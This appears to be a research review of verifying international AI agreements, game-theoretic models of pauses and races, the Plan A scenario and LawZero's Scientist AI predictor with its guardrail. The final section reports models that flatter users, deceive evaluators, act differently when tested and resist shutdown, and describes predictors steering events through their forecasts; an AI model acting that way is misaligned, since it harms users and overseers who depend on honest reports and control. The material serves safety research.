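|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, export controls |
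| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers, full monitoring of chip production |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters on chips, proof of training, signed statements that can withstand a hostile state, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Joint approval of each large run with keys held by several governments, limits on communication built into chips |

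The verification methods most needed for a treaty between rivals are generally the least mature, with site inspections the main exception. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough data centres, which means roughly 2032 to 2034 if work starts now. By Ansari's estimate, chip production could spread to more countries between about 2032 and 2036, after which today's chipmakers would have less power to impose new features on everyone. Inspections and registers could start much sooner, so a first agreement doesn't have to wait for the on-chip mechanisms.

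### A training run that shrinks

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

If better algorithms cut the required computation to a third each year, after two years the same result would take a ninth as much, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same cluster could finish in 32 days, or the developer could take the full 289 days at a site with about 1,100 chips, where the cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's.

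A fixed threshold doesn't account for this change. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run would need one today, but in a little over two years the same model could be trained without one. To keep covering models of that ability, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year. It would then apply to many more developers and to sites that are harder to find.

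Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Researchers have already recommended raising the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator could reasonably do this to reduce paperwork, but the change could exempt models more capable than those the rule originally covered.

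The yearly gain is uncertain. Scher and colleagues used the estimate of a factor of three in their 2025 draft agreement, and AI systems have since taken on more of the research that produces such gains. After two years, the example run would still take 72 days if the yearly factor were two, but less than three days if it were ten. Any agreement would therefore need a quick way to revise its threshold, as that draft has, and probably also tests of what models can do.

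A threshold on training can also miss gains in ability that require little computation. Adapting a finished model with further training typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and a smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers. Some companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links. It is unclear whether this could work for frontier models, but if it did, inspectors could no longer assume that a large training run needs a large building.

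These gains also make hidden chips more dangerous over time, even if a perfect register of new chips keeps a country from secretly acquiring more. With a threefold improvement each year, its existing hidden cluster could, after two years, do work that would originally have required a cluster nine times as large.

### Checking limits on research

Scher, who also worked on the 2025 draft, asks how governments could verify research restrictions like the ones it contains. Early experiments need little equipment. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need larger clusters, which are easier to detect.

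Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

- **Secret projects (8):** whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations, lie detection and public warnings from leaders.
- **Known organisations doing similar work (12):** automated reviews of code, resident auditors, monitoring of employees' devices, advance registration of research plans, checks before publication, signed statements from several employees and supervision of chip design, among others.
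- **Declared chips (5):** reviews of training methods and data, monitoring of what people use models for, detection of forbidden experiments and lists of approved models.
- **Limiting the spread (3):** preventing the development of AI systems that could do the forbidden research, preventing their spread, and protecting the algorithms and data that companies already have.

Intelligence gathering counts as two mechanisms in the first group, one for known suspects and one for unknown ones. Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all of those in the last group, support compliance but are not verification in the usual sense.

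Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best means of finding secret projects, while automated reviews suit organisations that inspectors already know about. Scher also sees value in reviewing training code on large, monitored clusters. A secret group might discover a better method using a few chips, but it would want a much larger cluster to exploit it. If it uses a monitored cluster, inspectors can spot the new method by comparing the code with known methods. The review doesn't help if the group has a secret cluster large enough for the training.

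Governments could set up whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements fairly easily. Monitoring how people use chips still needs substantial research. Some other ideas are doubtful, such as polygraph tests. The CIA requires them, but scientists haven't established that they are a reliable way to screen people.

The number of people to watch is currently manageable. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter for frontier AI. Criminal penalties might reduce the total effort spent on forbidden research to 1–10% of its former level, although Scher calls this guess speculative. Automation could make both estimates wrong, because an AI system that can do the research is easy to copy and harder to detect than a team of experts. Once such systems exist, a secret project needs only chips and may have few employees who could report it.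 An agreement made before then would be much easier to verify.

### Assurance and the risk of espionage

Every check reveals something about the country or company that allows it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups by the access they need. Satellites and other tools that a country can use on its own need little or no access, inspections need the host's permission, and the third group needs special rules for advanced hardware. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a country has and where it is, which would also help an enemy plan an attack. An inspector who reads training code could learn a company's most valuable methods.

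Cryptography can limit how much private data inspectors see. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party can run agreed code on its private data and give the other only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. An inspector might learn that a run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without seeing the model. But both parties then have to trust the machine that does the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that puts simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre and runs the private checks in a separate data centre that both parties have verified. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the same problem with a method for recording a cluster's traffic that doesn't need a processor both parties trust. Inspectors would still need other tools to determine from this record whether the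 work was permitted.

An off-switch that stops a chip when its licence expires gives power to whoever issues the licences. Other countries would expect this to be the United States and would have good reason to refuse. Requiring several governments to approve use of the switch might help, but Ansari finds no detailed design for this.

The suggested standard is equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, even if it can be broken. A government with advanced laboratories could probably alter a few chips without much trouble, but Ansari thinks that altering thousands one by one would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a flaw inserted during manufacture, because it could affect a whole batch. Evidence of tampering is useful if inspectors visit often enough to find it in time. In the example above, a monthly visit might find the broken seal only when the 32-day run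 was nearly complete.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to levels that governments managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation needed includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging for small sites, because AI chips give off no radiation for a border detector to find and the paper's conclusion mainly concerns development on thousands of specialised chips. It seems sensible for the United States and China to begin with chip counts, location checks and inspections of large sites, which would provide a fair amount of assurance before either side had to show the other its code.

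Researchers from both countries have started to work on this together. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspectors and auditors fit under oversight, rerunning segments of training under proof, and network taps or chip features under infrastructure. Combining the approaches makes sense because an inspector can see that a chip is present but not what it computes, and a proof about one training run can't show that there was no other.

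Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Joint development is important because a network tap designed by only one side could also be a spying device. Some people in China outside this group are also interested in technical evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong criticises the way American companies present their own restraint as responsible stewardship. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that public authorities and companies will need to be involved in testing practical arrangements. The two governments could begin those tests on a small cluster that holds no secrets, before agreeing to any limits.

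## When mutual restraint holds, and for how long

A government has less reason to break an agreement if its rival might find out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how likely detection must be for restraint to make sense for both sides. It also suggests that an agreement may work in its first year and stop working in its second, even if nobody has broken it.

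### Four outcomes for two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example with two countries, a leader and a follower in frontier AI. Each decides whether to pause or race. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each of two countries, and full strategic control is worth another 4. They share control equally if they make the same choice, but a country that races alone gets all of it. A catastrophe would wipe out these values, and its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The expected payoff is therefore 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for a country that races alone, and 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 =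 2.5 for each country if both pause.

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each country a higher payoff than pausing, whether the other pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or races (1.0 versus 0.6). Both would prefer a mutual pause, but mutual racing is the only outcome where neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Mutual restraint can also be stable if racing alone is dangerous enough. Suppose a country racing alone had a 36% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%. Its expected payoff would then be 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, so neither country would want to break the pause. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so each would need some assurance that the other would pause.

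Detection can have the same effect. Suppose the other country discovers the breakout in time and resumes its own programme, which leaves the cheater with 1.0. If the chance of this is *q*, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *q* to be at least 32%. Below that, racing is again the only stable outcome.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

A developer can give up some safety without giving up all of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

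A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on precautions when µ is small.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety and the chance of disaster is

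1 − µ/(*e* × *n*), or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*.

Restraint is harder to sustain with more teams because a team's precautions only matter if it wins. As the number of teams grows, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety, but a small cut still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

The formulas for all three information cases give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

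| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but the smaller its lead over the second team, the fewer precautions it can take and still win. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both µ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

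Adding teams can also lower the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 44% when µ = 2, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% when µ = 5, where capability matters much more. Whether the usual advice to keep the number of developers small holds therefore depends on how much speed developers can gain by taking risks.

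The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. The results therefore don't show that verifying an agreement is dangerous. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has paused give a country a reason to stay paused itself. But a chip count reveals capability as well as compliance, so the model is still a reason to share only the information the agreement requires. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals build trust or merge their projects, and that research move towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. The last suggestion is an early argument for influencing which designs are developed as well as the pace of development.

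*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how the amount of safety countries choose depends on how much they know about each other's capabilities. According to Gan, its central question is how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. Decisiveness is a useful addition because in the older model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Gan adds time, which makes it possible to ask how long restraint can last.

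### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader:

follower's progress per month = *a* × 2^(*t*/12) × *p* + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

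Here *a* is the follower's initial research speed and *t* is the time in months. The factor 2^(*t*/12) doubles every year because computing power quadruples every year, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Better AI also speeds up research, so *p* rises from 1 at the bottom of the scale to 10 at the top. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, 10.6% in the example, and stops if the follower catches up.

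If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, and the follower increasingly has to rely on its own research. With research at a constant speed *a* and a starting gap *G*, it would catch up in

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

A follower needs longer than its original lag to catch a halted leader. In the full example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan takes it from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI scenarios, and adjusts the model to fit it. The fit implies that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, though no one has measured the true share. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag 58%.

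The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing diffusion or the follower's own research. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better protection of algorithms, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. The comparison leaves out the cost of each measure, but it suggests that a country that wants time to be careful should protect its algorithms at least as seriously as it restricts chips.

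### The price of deterrence

Suppose both countries pause capability work but continue safety research. The response window is the time a country has to act on the other's breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. If the follower breaks out, Gan sets the leader's window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

Monitoring detects a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings per month. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − exp(−*m* × *w*). In the payoff table, this chance has to reach 32%, so *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, the minimum rate is 0.032 findings per month, or about one every 31 months on average.

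Both countries also have to be willing to pay. In the example monitoring costs each of them 27 × *m*, and each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race. Neither will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings per month. In general, cooperation can hold only if, for both countries,

ln[(breakout − race)/(pause − race)] ÷ window ≤ (pause − race) ÷ monitoring cost,

where "breakout", "race" and "pause" are the payoffs from an unanswered breakout, a mutual race and a mutual pause. If the countries differ, the side that is harder to deter sets the amount of monitoring, and the side that is less willing to pay sets the limit. In other words, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. The two limits meet at a critical window of 6.89 months.

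The injured country must also prefer restarting to waiting, which it does here because restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But mutual racing remains stable even when all the conditions hold, so the model shows when an agreement is possible but can't predict whether governments will reach one.

Even with this deterrence, a government that broke out would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, well above the gain of 1.5. The model's minimum would not satisfy anyone who, like Scher and colleagues, thinks a single successful breakout would be intolerable.

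### Why the window shrinks

Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that starts a secret programme later has more computing power for it, even though the gap in capability stays the same. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to detect a breakout would be quick enough at the start of the pause but not a year later.

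With less time, each month of monitoring has to be more thorough and therefore more expensive. The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After 24 months, the monitoring needed would leave each country with a payoff of 0.7, less than the 1.0 it expects from racing. Deterrence would still be technically possible, but neither country would pay for the monitoring.

The date moves considerably when Gan changes one condition at a time:

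| Condition | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

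Matched safety research helps because it makes the mutual pause safer without making a breakout more attractive. In the simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32% over a 36-month pause. Applying that cut to the payoff table raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The result for cheaper monitoring is limited instead by the pause's planned end. After month 31.8, the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the 36-month pause, so the leader restarts on schedule before a breakout can succeed.

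An agreement between closely matched countries is harder to keep. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at the original price, but the agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a breakout would put the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement could then start only if a country needed a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

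### Slowing down at home while a rival races

A country might try to make its own companies safer without waiting for an agreement. Gan tests several rules for doing this while the follower continues at full speed. With no restraint, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%, and the leader's AI accounts for 67 of those 80 percentage points.

One rule slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk from the leader's own AI under a ceiling. Another makes developers do their research with a model that is several months old. With no rival, the first rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the second would lower it to 68%. With the follower racing, the first raises the global chance to 97% and the second raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are very capable and dangerous, so the follower draws close and the world faces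 two dangerous programmes at once for longer.

Restraint lowers the global chance more when it starts earlier. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the chance falls to 41%. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, although the follower has caught up by the end. The timing of a domestic rule can therefore matter as much as how strict it is.

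These results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale. Gan mostly assumes that it does, for both programmes, perhaps because that country uses its AI for defence. If each programme remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in an unrestrained race, 99% under the risk ceiling and 97% under the older-model rule, so the two rules no longer raise the risk. A mutual pause also helps less. With a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under the main assumption and 79% under the other one.

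### Plan A and its five-year pause

Gan presents the clock as a test for Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would also force companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

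Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the plan would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace the existing chips. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. Owners move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country can audit the other.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate.
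5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use these systems, under close guard, for safety research.

The pause has to end because treaties tend to break down, better methods make small hidden sites more dangerous, and someone could use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would take more than ten years to become decisive. Gan's 12 months is much shorter, but it covers only the time a follower needs to reach the leader's frozen frontier, and most of that progress comes from diffusion.

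The five-year pause would run from 2035 to 2040, far longer than 18.9 months. But Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, and under Plan A it would be growing more slowly by then. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to the plan in which the stock of computing power grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, or by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2. In the middle of that range, the stock would take almost five years to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months. On this point alone, Plan A might come close to passing the test.

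Other parts of the plan would shorten the time that restraint lasts. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, and China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power. This would make the two countries more alike, and in Gan's model restraint is harder to sustain between similar countries. Forethought also worries about what would happen after restraint broke down. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. By 2040, an explosion that would once have taken a year might therefore take about a day.

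Plan A would deter cheating by letting each country destroy the other's computing power. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could attack the other's data centres without hitting the other's territory. Chips would also need regular permission signals from the other country. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres and much of its economy in return, and the cheater might already have copied its model elsewhere. In the payoff table, a country gains 0.4 by restarting rather than waiting. Nobody has shown a similar gain from destroying the other country's data centres.

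Forethought suggests first freezing the chip supply while letting software improve slowly. This would stop the hardware growth behind the time limit in Gan's analysis, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AI that gains ability through new algorithms may be harder to make safe. Forethought isn't sure this is the safer approach, but prefers to start with it because governments could add chips later more easily than they could persuade owners to destroy them.

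### How far to trust the dates

Under fairly simple assumptions, growing computing power shrinks the window for cooperation, but calculating specific dates requires many more inputs. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. Gan also chooses the cost of monitoring, the catastrophe risks in the payoff table and the leader's 12-month window. If the leader's window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

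The table's risks are also much lower than those in the simulation, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a 36-month mutual pause. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting after a breakout, because rejoining the race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, there is so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the original monitoring cost.

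It is also unclear whether overtaking a paused leader would be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frontier where the leader paused, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

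The model has just two countries, and more countries would complicate monitoring and response. Forethought gives the example of Europe reaching the frontier. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, America would have to rely on China to help enforce the agreement against Europe. China and Europe could also cheat together.

Gan treats each country as a single decision-maker with fixed values, so elections and lobbying play no part. A new president might care less about the risk than the one who signed the agreement, and chip companies would have a strong interest in ending the agreement. The model covers only one review at a time, but repeated negotiations could make cooperation easier because both governments would have future benefits to lose. It also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas in reality a false alarm could restart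 the race.

Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Including that risk would increase the burden of each finding, and in the model the agreement never starts if the original burden is doubled. Inspection methods that reveal less could therefore make an agreement possible even if they detected cheating no faster.

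## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

In Gan's main example, a mutual pause holds for about a year and a half, so its value depends partly on what researchers can build in that time. One candidate is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its central component estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design as a safer path than general-purpose agents. It was meant to help scientists, check agents' proposed actions, and assist research on smarter AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) later gave the technical argument, with requirements for the predictor and a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous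 one.

### Where unwanted goals could come from

Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that a system's answers may not reveal. They see two sources of it in ordinary training. The first is pretraining, which teaches a model to continue human text. People often write about wanting things, hiding their intentions and trying to stay alive, so a model that imitates their text well may also imitate the drives behind it. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers often use next. People rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, so it favours answers for their effect on the reader.

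If people rate agreement more highly than correction, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter users by agreeing with them, even when their beliefs are dangerous. The same training could favour deceiving evaluators, which is more serious. An agent with almost any goal also has a reason to keep running and gather resources, because both help with most tasks.

Experiments have found models that deceive, behave differently when tested and resist being shut down. Bengio and colleagues hypothesize that imitation and reward are the root cause of this behavior, but the experiments don't establish that. OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face break-in support the claim about reward but are not evidence about imitation.

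### One query through the system

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system's answer depends first on how it recorded its training data. If a web page claimed that the recipe works, an ordinary language model would learn to continue text like this. Scientist AI would record only that the claim appeared on a certain page on a certain date. It would record as plain facts only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results. Bengio and colleagues call the recorded event a "communication act" and this way of sorting data "contextualisation". For instance, it is true that the Flat Earth Society described the Earth as accelerating upwards, but the description itself should get a probability near zero because it conflicts with most of the other data.

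Whether the recipe works is a latent variable, something the data do not show directly and the predictor has to estimate. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a starting assumption, called the prior, with all the evidence:

P*ₙ*(*y* given *x*) = P₀(*y* given *x* and D*ₙ*).

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question, D*ₙ* is the set of *n* training records and P₀ is the prior, which gives simpler explanations of the world more weight. Nobody can calculate this exactly for questions about the real world, so a neural network, *Q*, learns to approximate it. Wiblin describes the change as replacing the question of what a human would say next with that of what is probably true.

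For a hard question, a second component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that bear on the answer, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose the Explainer proposes that the reaction works at room temperature. The predictor gives this a probability of 60%, and gives the recipe an 85% chance of success if it is true and 10% if it is false. The answer is then

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55.

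The 55% figure comes from LawZero, and the hypothesis and its numbers are invented for illustration. In practice the system would sample many sets of hypotheses and average the results. It could also show the hypotheses to the user as an explanation.

Before the answer goes out, ordinary code called the Scaffold asks the predictor how likely a designated harm is if the user receives the 55%, and how likely it is if the user receives nothing. With *p*₁ and *p*₀ as the two probabilities, the added risk is

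ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)], or zero if this is negative.

If the added risk reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer and the user sees "noprediction". LawZero puts *p*₁ at 30%. If *p*₀ were 1%, the added risk would be about 3.7, which is well above a threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail would block the answer.

This scale makes the guardrail sensitive to rare catastrophes. A rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 33% to 50%. This helps only if the predictor can tell such small probabilities apart. Using the rule also means assuming that withholding an answer is safe, which might not be true for a doctor in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to separate analysis.

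LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but a complete system loses some usefulness with every answer it withholds, and it withholds more answers under a stricter threshold.

The Scaffold can check an agent's proposed actions in the same way. In the Hugging Face break-in, a separate system would then have assessed the risk instead of the agents themselves. It would have estimated a probability, whereas some other designs require a proof of safety. Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

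### What training may not reward

LawZero explains that a predictor might learn to influence events if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release, because it could earn the reward by causing the outcome it predicted. It gives the example of a Brazil football player, who can make a forecast of defeat come true by playing badly.

Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. It requires that training not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the actual, expected or desired effects of people using its answers. This rules out much of ordinary reinforcement learning.

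| Training signal for the predictor | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| People rate its answers, and training strengthens the ones they like | No |
| It earns a reward when a task succeeds | No |
| It earns a reward when a disaster fails to follow its forecast | No |
| Developers keep the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release | No |
| Training compares its probabilities with those that a fixed set of records supports | Yes |
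| Developers add later events to the records for a new training run | Yes |

The third row is included because even a preference for good outcomes would give the predictor a reason to slant its answers. Safety rules belong in the Scaffold, where people can read them. A separate component could still learn which searches to run, as long as success means a closer match to the posterior. The rule also restricts business decisions. A company that offered customers three versions and kept the most popular would be selecting a predictor for its effects on people.

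The system can be trained to predict consequences, including what would follow if it published a certain forecast, as long as the target answer comes from the fixed records.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, as a symmetry. For any reshuffling of possible futures that changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities, consequence-invariant training treats a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time, and the published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor with a hidden preference for position 10 could push the marker toward it by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

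The symmetry rules that strategy out. Left and right are interchangeable in the example, so an invariant predictor must push to the right at −*z* exactly as much as it pushes to the left at *z*, and can't push either way at zero. Steering towards 10 requires a push to the right at zero. But a predictor that steered towards zero would still be invariant, because zero is its own mirror image. How much protection invariance gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed. They also acknowledge that invariance is difficult to test for from a system's behaviour.

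### The safety bound

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Theorem 5.26 limits the chance of this at any training step:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*bad × *R*shell.

The terms have precise meanings:

- The harmful event, *H*, is an outcome that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight.
- A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H*, the scale in the guardrail formula, by more than a set limit, *A*safe. The comparison is with a system that withholds every answer, and the posterior supplies the probabilities.
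- A loss band contains all predictors whose answers are about equally far from the posterior overall.
- *R*shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- *C*bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

The bound holds because the dangerous share in every band is at most *C*bad × *R*shell, and the overall chance is a weighted average of these shares. If *R*shell were one in a billion and training multiplied the share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

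The inequality requires only that *C*bad be finite and that training never reach a kind of predictor that a random start could not produce. But the bound is small only if *C*bad and *R*shell are both small, and nobody can calculate either one directly. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small *C*bad, because training receives no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. *R*shell should be small for harms that need many coordinated errors, because most ways of being wrong don't contribute to a particular harm.

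An appendix makes the second argument more exact. Within one loss band, the chance is at most

exp(*K* + *K*₀ + ln *N* − *d* × Ψ).

Here *d* is roughly the number of questions on which the predictor can err, *N* is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm, and Ψ measures how quickly such patterns become rare as *d* grows. *K*₀ corrects for a random start that already favours dangerous predictors, and *K* corrects for accidental clues to danger in the training signals. Because *d* is enormous, the result is tiny unless Ψ is close to zero. As Bengio and colleagues note, Ψ could be close to zero if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

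One proposed test of the argument is to search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. The search could refute the claim that *R*shell is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't confirm the claim. It would also be hardest for accurate predictors, which matter most, because random parameters almost never produce one.

The wider safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect predictor. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to raise the natural log-odds of a harm by up to 0.5, and 100 answers each raise them by 0.1. Every answer is allowed, but if the increases accumulate, they total 10, which multiplies the odds of the harm by about 22,000. A designer therefore also has to limit the total risk over the system's whole period of use.

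### Forty mistakes at once

A predictor's errors can be far more dangerous when they share a cause. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the risk at each of 40 steps, with a 10% chance of doing so at any one step. The chance that it underestimates the risk at all 40 is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the errors are independent, but 10% if one shared flaw causes all of them.

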